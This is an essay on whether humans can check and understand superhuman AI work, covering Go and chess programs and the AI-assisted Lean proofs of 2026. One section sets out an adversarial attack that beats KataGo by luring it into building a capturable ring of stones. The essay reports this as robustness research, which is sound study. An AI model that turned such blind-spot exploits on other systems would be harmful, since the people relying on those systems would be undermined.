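Sudan admits that few people want to talk to an alien only to solve PSPACE problems. Goldreich, Juba and Sudan (2011), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication*, therefore generalise the result to other goals, such as getting an unfamiliar printer to print. They find that someone who can sense whether they are making progress can overcome the misunderstanding, and that in certain settings this ability is necessary. Sensing progress is easy with a printer, because the page either comes out or doesn't, but it would be much harder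 for someone who wanted advice on raising a child.

### What the verifier knows

Aaronson distinguishes three things that people call a proof. The first is an explanation that makes a mathematician certain and, ideally, gives them understanding. The second is a series of symbols in which each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The third is any process that can end in a particular way only if the statement is true, such as an interactive proof or a probabilistically checkable proof. Any formal proof can be rewritten in a probabilistically checkable format, so that a checker can be confident the whole proof is valid after reading only 10 or 20 binary digits, chosen at random in the right way. If someone rewrote the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof in this format, a person could check it after reading almost none of it.

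Aaronson also proposes that much of what we call knowledge is having an efficient method for answering a whole family of questions, as when someone knows Spanish or the rules of bridge. This helps explain what people lack when they can check an answer but could not have found it. Most people who can multiply can confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591. The same people may be stuck if asked for the prime factors of 1591, although the same equation answers both questions, because they have a fast method for multiplying but none for factoring.

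When Aaronson was writing, the largest known prime was 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1. "The first prime after that one" also picks out exactly one number, and a program could certainly find it eventually, but nobody would say that we know it. Aaronson suggests this is because we have an efficient method for writing out the digits of 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1 but not those of the next prime.

By this standard, the person who has questioned the alien knows one fact about chess but has no method for answering the next question. Understanding a result requires something closer to having that method, and probably more, since a person can carry out an efficient method by rote, like the person following the rules in Searle's room.

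A verifier can be convinced that a statement is true without understanding why. Aaronson mentions that 1,001 pigeons cannot sit in 1,000 holes if no two share a hole. Written as logical conditions, with one variable for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole, this becomes a formula with about a million variables. Large classes of algorithms need exponentially many steps to establish that no assignment of values to the variables meets all the conditions. A powerful prover could use the sumcheck protocol to convince a verifier of this, but a verifier who saw only the formula would have no idea why it was true. Anyone told that the variables stand for pigeons and holes would quickly see why, and would also see that 1,000 pigeons would fit.

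Before people can use any of these methods, someone has to put the question into mathematical form. That is easy for chess, whose rules are complete, and much harder for "is this drug safe?" or "is this loan decision fair?" An interactive proof about a badly chosen formula gives near-certainty about the wrong question, and the proof won't reveal the mistake. People have to judge whether the formula captures what they meant, just as they must read the statement of a computer-checked theorem to see whether it says what they intended.

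For some questions there may be no such formula. Aaronson raises the possibility that no efficient procedure can recognise great poetry, let alone write it. Composing it would then not be a problem in NP, and the theory of checking would not apply to it. Proposals to have AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge try to extend the idea of an interactive proof to such questions, where no theorem guarantees that the judge won't be persuaded by a mistake.

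## What have people learned from machines that play better than they do?

A board game has complete rules, and anyone can find out who plays better by having the players compete, without worrying about whether a formula captures what people meant. Games also provide years of evidence. The best publicly available chess programs drew level with the top human players between 2002 and 2006, and in 2016 a program beat one of the greatest living Go players. Researchers have since measured how human play changed.

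### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. Its move 37 in the second game, a black stone in a largely open area on the right side of the board, astonished the commentators and Lee.

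AlphaGo had learned partly from human games, so it could estimate how likely a human was to play any given move. In a statement after the match, reprinted by History of Information, DeepMind put the probability for move 37 at 1 in 10,000. About 325 points were still empty, so a person picking one at random would have been about thirty times more likely to choose it. Human players had learned to avoid moves like this rather than merely overlooking them.

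AlphaGo had also played millions of games against itself, and it chose the move because, based on those games, it was likely to succeed. Fan Hui, the European champion who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo the previous October, found the move odd at first and then beautiful. "It's not a human move," he said. Google DeepMind quotes Lee as saying, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

Players can now explain the move in a few sentences. It is a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it down towards the edge. Players had long used shoulder hits against stones on the third line from the edge, but traditional teaching held that using one against a fourth-line stone gave the opponent too much territory along the side. AlphaGo gave up that territory in return for influence over the centre.

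*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) still gives move 37 as a prominent example of knowledge that only machines have. That was a fair description in March 2016, but it is hard to apply to an idea that a teacher can now explain in a minute. Judging when the move is worth playing is much harder than explaining it, because that depends on the whole board.

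### How Go players changed

*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. The study used KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, to score the first 60 moves of each game. If KataGo's preferred move would give a 52% chance of winning and the professional's move 50%, the professional's move scored 98 out of 100.

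The quality of human Go play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of similar programs in 2017. Players also became more original. As the stock of recorded games grew over the decades, the first move in a game to produce a sequence nobody had played before tended to come later and later. After 2016 it suddenly started coming earlier.

New moves also became better. Shin and colleagues compared moves by the same player at the same stage of the game. They found that before AlphaGo a new move was on average 0.61 percentage points of win probability worse than a familiar one. Afterwards, familiar moves were 0.60 points better than before and new moves were 1.11 points better, so the difference shrank to about 0.09. A player makes thirty of the first sixty moves, so an improvement of 0.6 points a move adds up to about 18 points of win probability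 that the player no longer gives away.

Shin and colleagues tested whether the players had simply memorised the programs' moves. The improvement remained when they removed the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's first choice. It also appeared in moves 21 to 50, although 99% of games have left all known sequences by move 21. Players also replied better when an opponent departed from the program's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would not help. Finally, the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the record, as if those games had been played before AlphaGo. Human moves copied from those games would then no longer have counted as new, but the results hardly changed.

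These tests make pure memorisation very unlikely, but they do less to distinguish understanding from looser kinds of copying. A player who had memorised another program's top-ranked move, or KataGo's second-ranked move, would count as having departed from KataGo. Still, a player who makes better moves in positions nobody has seen before is applying something general, which is part of understanding an idea.

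Two studies suggest that Go players learned more from having a program to consult than from seeing AlphaGo win. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a study by Choi and colleagues in which the quality of Go moves stayed roughly level until a free program came out in early 2017, almost a year after AlphaGo's match. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off about two points higher, with young players gaining most. In another study, players with access to such programs improved, while players in the Korean army, who had no access, did not improve significantly, though they may also have had less time for Go. With a program at home, a player can try a different move and see at once how the evaluation changes.

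### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Go players worked out the programs' ideas for themselves. Schut and colleagues tried to extract ideas directly from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without studying human games.

AlphaZero searches through many continuations and chooses the one it rates best. Its neural network produces thousands of numbers for each position in a continuation. The researchers looked for weightings that use as few of these numbers as possible and give a higher total at every step of the chosen continuation than at the same step of the rejected ones. They treated each such weighting as a concept. They assumed that AlphaZero preferred a continuation because it contained more of something, such as active pieces, or less of something, such as danger to the king. To find advanced concepts, they used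 positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

Many of the candidates were likely to be familiar ideas or quirks of a single position, so the researchers tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero. They chose a version that picked the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the others. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then dropped 27.1% of the rest because patterns from AlphaZero's games did not consistently describe them better than patterns from human games. Together, the two tests left 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates.

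Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, each tried to find the best move in puzzles illustrating three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and calculations, but without names or verbal explanations for the concepts. Finally, they tried new puzzles illustrating the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0 to 5 out of 12, from 4 to 7 out of 12, from 3 to 5 out of 12, and from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together they solved 25% of the first puzzles and 47% of the new ones.

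In one puzzle, the grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour takes an extra move, but the pushed pawn leaves Black's king exposed. White can later give up the queen, the most valuable piece, for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. A player who follows this can explain why the plan works and when it would fail.

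It is harder to say what this puzzle has in common with the others that illustrate the same concept. Schut and colleagues roughly describe the concept as exploiting an opponent's weakness to improve the placement of one's own pieces, but they admit that this may not capture it fully. So the grandmasters got better at applying something that neither they nor the researchers could precisely define.

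The evidence is encouraging but thin. The grandmasters' performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The study had no comparison group of equally strong players who practised without AlphaZero's solutions, so the grandmasters may simply have become more alert to strange moves. The researchers think this is less likely for players who constantly look for unusual ideas, and they call the study a proof of concept. Their earlier preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), described AlphaZero's extra knowledge as "ultimately not beyond human grasp". The study can't establish that in general, because the researchers tested only concepts that another machine had already learned. The discarded concepts may include some too difficult for people, but also many too trivial to teach.

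### Beating a Go program with a borrowed strategy

People have also learned from a machine how to defeat another machine. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but it generally plays so poorly that human amateurs beat it.

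The program gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often corrects this estimate only one move before the capture.

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied records of these games and then used the strategy without computer help. Pelrine won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server, and won even after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would beat practically any opponent. Others have since used the strategy against several other leading programs.

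KataGo had been public since 2019, and as far as the researchers know, none of the many people who played against it or studied with it had found this weakness. Once the attacking program had found it, the attack was easy enough to understand that a person could learn it from examples, explain it and carry it out.

The gap in KataGo's play has been hard to close. Its developer added such positions to its training in December 2022, but Wang and colleagues retrained their attacker, and it began winning again. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), another attacker won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo explored 65,536 possibilities before each move. Each attack uses a different shape, and a human player can handle all of them easily.

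These victories didn't require anyone to play Go better than KataGo. The strategy works only against opponents with this blind spot, so learning it gives a person almost no advantage against other people.

### Endgame tables

Chess players have had perfect answers to some positions for decades, but have learned much less from them. An endgame table lists the best move in every position with a given small number of pieces. A program builds it backwards from all the checkmates, marking every position from which a player can force mate in one move, then two, and so on. Tables now cover all positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings. Some of the wins take more than 500 moves.

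Early attempts to learn from the tables had mixed results. In the 1970s the computer scientist Ken Thompson built one for king and queen against king and rook, an ending that experts considered a routine win for the queen. Walter Browne, the US champion, bet that he could beat the table's defence within 50 moves from a position that perfect play wins in 31, but he failed. He then studied the ending, tried again from another position, and captured the rook on the fiftieth move.

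In 1983 Thompson's table for two bishops against a knight showed that the bishops can force a win, though it may take up to 66 moves. For more than a century, players had believed that the knight could hold a draw from a certain defensive position. They learned the result at once, but few could reproduce the method. Players learned more from the tables for simpler endings. In the 1990s the grandmaster John Nunn studied these tables systematically and wrote books that drew from them principles and typical manoeuvres a player can use. Nobody seems to have done this for the 500-move wins.

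In an online discussion about superintelligence, David Manheim, who writes on AI risk, suggested that people can mostly follow superhuman chess, since it is still chess. The essayist Gwern answered that the endgame tables are inscrutable. A knight move may be good because it attacks two pieces at once, but a perfect move in a 50-move win may have no such reason, only the fact that a search through all the possibilities favours it. Gwern thought that probably no mind, however intelligent, could understand such a move, just as nobody can explain why the billionth digit of pi is what it is.

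Manheim replied that exhaustive search is different from intelligence. A program finds these moves by checking every possibility, which takes no insight that people lack. Exhaustive search is impossible in larger domains, such as all possible viruses or microscopic machines, so an AI system that designed a good one would need something more like the judgement behind move 37. Manheim worried that if such judgement works widely, AI systems could do things that humans cannot understand. If those domains resemble chess endgames instead, AI systems will be stuck too.

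Another participant doubted that the endgames are beyond explanation. They suggested that there may be an elegant way of looking at the endgames that nobody has found, and that today's AI may not understand human readers well enough to write a textbook on them.

Gwern's comparison with pi is a good one. A short program can calculate the digits of pi, and a short program can build an endgame table from the rules of chess. In that sense both have a compact explanation, and a person with enough time could follow every step. But there may be no shortcut from the rules to a particular digit or move. Nobody has proved that the long endgames have no shortcuts, and Nunn's work is a reason to expect some in endings where nobody has looked hard. If there are none, these moves are like the memorised coin tosses, which an AI can look up faster than a person but cannot explain either. The tables are therefore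 poor evidence that cleverer minds have ideas we cannot understand, but they do show that a system can win by a series of actions that nobody, including its makers, can explain.

### How much of the skill have people absorbed?

People have learned a good deal from these machines if skill is measured by how often they choose the same moves as a strong program. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes an analysis of 300 years of Go, in which human players agreed more and more often with a program similar to AlphaGo's successor. Agreement rose steeply after such programs became public in 2017.

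In chess the change was more gradual. Bilalić and colleagues used the program Stockfish to assess over 11.6 million moves played between 1985 and 2021 by the top 20 players, the top 20 juniors and the top 20 players over 65. Play mostly improved steadily. The juniors jumped ahead in the late 1990s, when powerful home computers and the internet arrived. The new neural-network programs of the late 2010s produced no clear gain among the best players, whose accuracy fell slightly in 2020 and 2021. One possible reason is that chess players had already trained with superhuman programs for more than ten years, whereas Go players went from having none to having several within about two years.

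People have absorbed almost none of the machines' skill, if skill means winning on equal terms. Stockfish is rated over 3550, and Magnus Carlsen, the best human chess player, is rated 2851. Bilalić and colleagues estimate that Carlsen would have to play it about a thousand times to have a chance of winning one game. The rating gap is larger in Go. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports no human rating above 3900 and a rating of 5185 for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's self-taught successor.

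Handicap games are more informative because they show how large the difference is. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul with two extra stones, worth about 18 points. He lost the first and won the other two. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), some analysts had thought before the match that he might need as many as six stones. Park Jung-sang, a commentator and professional player, believed that without ten years of training with AI, winning would have been difficult even with three stones. If so, the training was worth at least one stone, and a difference of about two remains.

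This is a rough estimate from three games, and the conditions favoured the human. Shin Jin-seo had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns (*韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, a 2026 report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报). He said afterwards that he still couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones. He had said beforehand that a human victory in an even game was "currently impossible" (International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*).

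His first two games show both the value and the limits of learned material. In the second, he answered KataGo's opening with a long sequence of moves that players have studied since AlphaGo made it popular. He played more than 50 moves of it without a mistake, which settled a quarter of the board and left KataGo less room to complicate the game (Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*). In the first game, he met an unfamiliar move early on. He later miscalculated in one corner and lost, after his estimated chance of winning had been above 99%.

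Schut and colleagues name three possible sources of superhuman ability: computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people don't have. A lesson can pass on the last two, but not computing power. KataGo can reportedly examine 26,000 variations in 20 seconds. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need 72 hours for a single move, and about four years of full-time work for the 110 or so moves KataGo made in the last game against Shin Jin-seo. In Aaronson's terms, the slowdown factor is about 13,000, close to the 10,000 in his first example.

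Computing power seems to account for much of the difference. Wang and colleagues estimate that the KataGo network they attacked, when it plays its first choice without looking ahead, is about as strong as a top-100 European player, which is far from superhuman. The rest of its strength comes from combining this judgement with search. A person who has learned every idea KataGo uses would still have to notice, within a few minutes, which one matters most in each new position, and one oversight can lose the game.

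The programs also keep improving. In 2017 Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, lost 3–0 to an improved AlphaGo and concluded that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". A few months later AlphaGo Zero beat that version 89–11, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*. Even someone who had mastered everything in the earlier program's play would by then have been behind the newest one.

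Grandmasters who could not find AlphaZero's moves could often explain them after seeing them, and some then found similar moves themselves. Carlsen said in 2019 that AlphaZero had made him "a very different player". In an essay on the recent wave of AI mathematics, the newsletter writer Alberto claims that Carlsen can never beat Stockfish and "can't even understand what it does or why". The first claim is close to the truth, but the second doesn't follow from it.

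## What do the AI proofs of 2026 show?

A mathematical proof consists of reasons, whereas Stockfish gives people a move without one, but an AI's proofs can still be hard to understand. AI systems solved hundreds of long-standing open problems between September and late November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*. Mathematicians recognised some arguments within days as old techniques. In other cases they knew that a theorem was true, but nobody could explain why.

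### What was surprising about the Riemann proof

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how closely a formula can predict the number of primes up to a given size. There are 78,498 primes up to a million, and a standard formula gives about 78,628, which is 130 too many. The hypothesis implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the size, and the square root of a million is 1,000. Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, which encodes the primes. He conjectured that, apart from some trivial exceptions, all the points where the function equals zero lie on a single line.

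Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the Riemann Hypothesis was true, as Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* points out, so the early date of the proof was surprising but its conclusion was not. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reports that about five weeks before the announcement, Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, had said that a proof needed "something beyond current AI" and would come "maybe 2050". OpenAI had announced a partial result on 6 October. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told Hindustan Times that he had never expected to see even that in his lifetime, and that the full proof was "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

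The argument surprised Levent Alpöge too, although he had steered Claude towards it. It derives from Stepanov's method, which mathematicians had used on a simpler, related problem. With this method, they prove that a set of points is small by finding a polynomial that has a zero repeated many times at every point of the set. For example, the polynomial (x − 3)² has a zero at x = 3 that counts twice. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold zero at every point of a set, the set contains at most ten points.

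Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to a repeated zero. In the note that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge credits Claude with proposing a substitute, a long chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each link takes the place of one repetition. The number of links had to be about the square root of the upper limit of the sum over primes, so a sum that runs up to a million needs about 1,000 links. Alpöge expected this line to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", but added, "And yet, what else could it be?" Like an amateur who sees a queen sacrifice played out, he had not foreseen the idea, but once he saw it he could hardly imagine another.

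### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge published 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, without a paper. Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had posted four questions to ask about any AI-generated proof in Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) matches these questions to the checks that volunteers ran in the two days after Alpöge published the code.

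Buzzard asked whether the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis matches what mathematicians mean by it. Only people can settle this, and they had to do so by reading the statement. It came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where it had been for some time without a proof. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) explains that Lean users write "sorry" in place of a missing proof and carry on, and the Riemann hypothesis had been one such "sorry". Because the statement was older than the proof, nobody could have written it to suit Claude's argument.

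He also asked whether the code compiles. Andrew Sutherland of MIT and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo each compiled every file without an error (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

Code can compile and still prove a different theorem, for instance by redefining a term, so Buzzard next asked whether this code proves the theorem as stated. A program called Comparator checks that the finished theorem matches the original statement. Volunteers also searched the files for "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and found none. The main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

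The last question was whether the proof exploits a bug in the kernel, the small program that checks each step. The volunteers answered it by running independently written kernels, which are unlikely to share a bug. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that con-leche took a little over three minutes to check the proof and another checker, nanoda, about 28 minutes. On 21 November, a day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities announced that they had "full confidence" in the proof.

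The checks cover five theorems: the Riemann hypothesis itself and four versions of the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which describe primes within regular sequences, such as those that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that mathematicians often use the name "generalised Riemann hypothesis" for a claim about much broader families of functions, which these theorems do not cover. On 29 November, Axiom Math extended the method to some of those families. Its code assumes three results from outside Lean as axioms, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*.

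On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on it without AI for almost twelve years. About eight hours later Vakil reported that readers using AI models had found problems in it. Masullo presumably understood the draft better than anyone, but could not yet vouch for it. Alpöge, by contrast, could vouch for all of his proof but had not mastered large parts of it.

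### From 17 million lines to six pages

Reading Alpöge's code at ten seconds a line would take 24 working years. Someone who did this would have followed the proof without understanding it, because the files contain no comments to indicate what any of their roughly 819,000 theorems and lemmas is for.

Before the announcement, film-makers had spent about a year and a half asking mathematicians how they would feel if an AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Lean accepted and no human could understand. HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ* summarises the answers. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said people might fail to understand such a proof either because nobody has explained it well or because it is so complicated that a person could not finish reading it in a lifetime.

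Most of the Riemann proof's length turned out to be bad explanation. Alpöge soon admitted that his code contained many unnecessary parts. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, published two rewritten versions, one of about 300,000 lines and a compact one of about 76,000. Both prove the same five theorems, and both passed independent checks. Reading the compact version full time would take about five weeks at ten seconds a line, which is surely too fast for lines this dense. Even at ten minutes a line, one person could read it in a little over six years.

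Fermat's Last Theorem is another reason not to infer much from the line count. Mathematicians have understood its proof since the 1990s, and Buzzard began translating it into Lean in 2024. *Calabi-Yau at 50* reports that Claude finished the project in eleven days in autumn 2026, producing about fourteen million lines. That is nearly as long as the formal proof of a theorem that nobody could explain, even though people can teach Fermat's Last Theorem to graduate students.

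Removing waste from code does not produce an explanation, though, and several people have tried to write one. Rubinstein finished a 265-page guide by 22 November with help from three AI systems, and has also set out the basic argument in 15 steps. According to Root.cz, one of its central ideas is a conflict between how divisible certain objects must be and how large they can be. Such a conflict can show that something is zero. For example, a whole number that is divisible by 1,000 and lies strictly between −1,000 and 1,000 must be zero.

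On 2 December Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published a six-page note called *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*. It proves that the Riemann hypothesis is true if a particular running total never grows faster than a stated rate, as MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) describes. To get the total, one evaluates a certain weighted sum over primes at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on, multiplies the value at j⁴ by 4j³, which is roughly the distance to the next fourth power, and adds up the results. A single zero off the critical line would make the total swing so far upwards that it exceeded the limit.

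Someone who understands this can say what would be different if the hypothesis were false, which is part of understanding a proof. But Holtz's note leaves the hardest part of the argument, showing that the total stays under the limit, to the Lean proof. Rubinstein's guide goes further and reduces this part to thirteen hypotheses in the ordinary language of number theory, but it proves none of them outright. So by early December people had checked the whole proof and could explain how its last part works, but they still relied largely on machines for the central inequality.

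Two much longer accounts, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, are attempts to set out the whole argument in ordinary mathematical prose. AI systems did much of the writing, and nobody has independently reviewed either account in full. Lean's guarantee applies to the code, not to a translation of it. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, which shows that the written proof and the Lean proof in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem do not correspond. A person who studied only the written proof would be following an argument that Lean had never checked. Anyone who learns the Riemann proof from an AI-written account could face the same problem.

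### Proving a result again

Mathematicians can also come to understand a theorem by finding their own proof. In August 2026, before the full proof, Alpöge and a colleague, Furman, used Claude to show that slightly more than two thirds of the zeros of the zeta function lie on the critical line, up from a previous record of slightly more than 5/12. By November, Ye (2026), in *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, had obtained the same bound from a paper by Bombieri and another by Murty and Zaharescu. Ye asks whether someone could have combined the two 26 years before Claude. If so, the missing step was within human reach for all those years, and nobody predicted it only because nobody thought of combining the papers.

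Matrix multiplication is a different case because many experts expected the wrong answer. A matrix is a grid of numbers. The school method for multiplying two n by n grids takes about n³ steps, so doubling n multiplies the work by eight. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that reduces this factor to seven. Theorists call the power of n in the best possible method the exponent, and over decades they showed that it is at most about 2.37. Many thought its true value was 2, which would mean that doubling n only quadruples the work.

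An OpenAI system proved that the exponent is exactly 9/4, so doubling n multiplies the work by about 4.76. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* counts this among the shocks of those weeks. OpenAI published the faster method in October and the proof that no faster one exists on 24 November. By then, according to a later article in Maier's newsletter, outside researchers had already proved for themselves that the October method works. They did so in less than two months, after the field had failed for decades to reach that result.

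The October half is easier to understand. It gives a method, so people can try it on small grids, see that it gives the right answer, and count the steps. The November half is a claim about every possible method, including those nobody has thought of, so trials cannot confirm it. OpenAI formalised the exponent in Lean, which settles that the claim is true. Someone who understood the claim could also explain what goes wrong for a method that aims for an exponent of 2.2. Another proof that 9/4 is achievable would not help explain that.

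*Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) lists several other October results that outsiders worked through. Alex Kontorovich wrote a direct Lean proof of one of them, the partial result on the Riemann hypothesis. The relevant zeros were already known to have real parts between 0 and 1. The October result narrows this range to between 1/12 and 11/12, while the full hypothesis is that the real parts are all exactly 1/2. Joris Roos worked on a theorem in another field, using a plan based on OpenAI's own argument. Peter Murphy used one of OpenAI's formal theorems in new proofs. This last kind of use requires the least understanding, since one can build on a theorem without knowing why it holds.

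### A specialist reads an AI's argument

Henry Yuen, a theorist of quantum computing, has described encountering an AI proof in a field he knows well. He spent a couple of years of graduate school on quantum parallel repetition, which concerns games between a referee and two players who cannot talk to each other but may share entangled quantum particles. Suppose the players' best chance of winning one round is 90%. If they play ten rounds one after another, their chance of winning them all is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the referee asks all ten questions at once, each player can consider all of them when choosing each answer, and the pair may do better than 35%.

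Ran Raz had proved that for players without quantum particles the chance still falls exponentially as the number of rounds grows. In 2016 Yuen proved a weaker result for quantum players, that the chance falls at least polynomially. After 1,000 rounds, a chance that falls polynomially, like 1/n, is still one in 1,000, while one that falls exponentially, like 0.9ⁿ, is less than one in 10⁴⁵. Yuen always meant to return to the problem, and in early summer 2026 he had GPT 5.5 work on it, without much progress. About a month later an internal OpenAI model solved it.

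Yuen responded to the proof in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2 August 2026). The proof began where Yuen's paper had stopped, so Yuen was as well prepared to read it as anyone. Yuen presumed that it was correct, partly because there was said to be a Lean version, and thought an afternoon might be enough to check the calculations. But Yuen also wrote, "I don't understand it yet," and could not see why anyone would have tried this approach, whether some wider theory makes it the obvious thing to do, or what else it could prove.

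These questions are about grasping the proof, so checking or following it would not answer them. Part of the trouble was plainly that the proof was badly explained. The paper has pages of routine preparation before it introduces its one new construction, deep in the fourth section, as if it were nothing special. OpenAI also released an account of the model's reasoning, but it went straight from the problem to the right idea. Yuen questioned ChatGPT for an hour and was frustrated by answers that mixed jargon from three fields.

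Quantum parallel repetition was one of ten results that OpenAI announced at about the same time. Experts found another of the ten quite easy to understand. It proved that computing the permanent, a number calculated from an n-by-n grid of numbers, takes at least about n² log log n additions and multiplications. In the comments under Aaronson's *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, a reader called Robert recognised the argument as an application of a method that Baur and Strassen published in the 1980s. He thought anyone in the field who tried to prove such a bound would have arrived at something similar. Another commenter complained that the paper explained the classical techniques at length without crediting them, as though they were new.

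Aaronson asked why, in that case, the bound for such a famous problem had been stuck at n² for decades. Part of the answer may be that people in the field wanted other results more than a slightly better bound. Nobody had written the proof down before the AI did, but specialists who read it could say within days where its ideas came from, what it could not do, and why it was unlikely to lead to anything stronger.

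A third case from August shows how much a human go-between can help. In 1947 Heinz Hopf asked which spheres have a complex structure, meaning that one can cover the sphere with patches, describe each patch by complex numbers, and pass smoothly from one patch to the next. By 1951 only the six-dimensional sphere remained undecided. Alpöge announced that Claude had found a structure on it, and published a paper of nearly 100 pages that the geometer Mohammed Abouzaid called "so poorly written that it will take a while to check". Kakaes reports in *Transformation* that Phillip Engel of the University of Illinois in Chicago did all the computations he needed to be convinced, then wrote a note that streamlined the argument. Some experts had been confident that no such structure existed, because an influential 1996 paper had asserted this. Abouzaid warned that although a formal proof had made people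 sure of the result, they had only begun to digest it.

### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians were already in this position in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions always differ. They showed that a smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. A computer then confirmed that none of these arrangements could appear in such a map, so no map needs five colours.

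Most mathematicians can follow this plan, and many can explain it. But the only reason they can give for why every arrangement on the list turns out as it should is that the computer tried them all. Other researchers later cut the list to 633, but HeadTopics reports Tao as saying that nobody has found a conceptually clear proof. Tao concludes that solving a problem does not always provide a clear explanation of it.

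The Riemann proof is now in a similar state: people can explain its outline but leave the hard core to the computer. Its Lean code shrank by a factor of more than 200 in five days, while the list of map arrangements took two decades to shrink by a factor of about three. But most of what Sernau's team removed was padding, and the list of arrangements had much less of that. The two cases would really differ if someone found a short reason for Holtz's inequality, but so far nobody has.

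There is some reason to expect one. Tao said in March that mathematicians value problems like this because a solution should require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. The four-colour proof offered little of either. The Riemann argument connects the primes with elliptic curves and theta functions in a way that surprised experts. People can learn such a connection, use it elsewhere and try to simplify it.

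### Is an unreadable proof a proof?

The mathematicians in the film disagreed about this question, not knowing that it would soon arise in practice. Jordan Ellenberg of the University of Wisconsin–Madison said that, for him, a 20-billion-token Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody could read would not count as a proof. Leo de Moura, who created Lean, thought that high confidence in the result would be a great achievement even if nobody understood the proof at first, and that researchers could then take it apart and study the pieces. That is roughly what happened in the days after 20 November.

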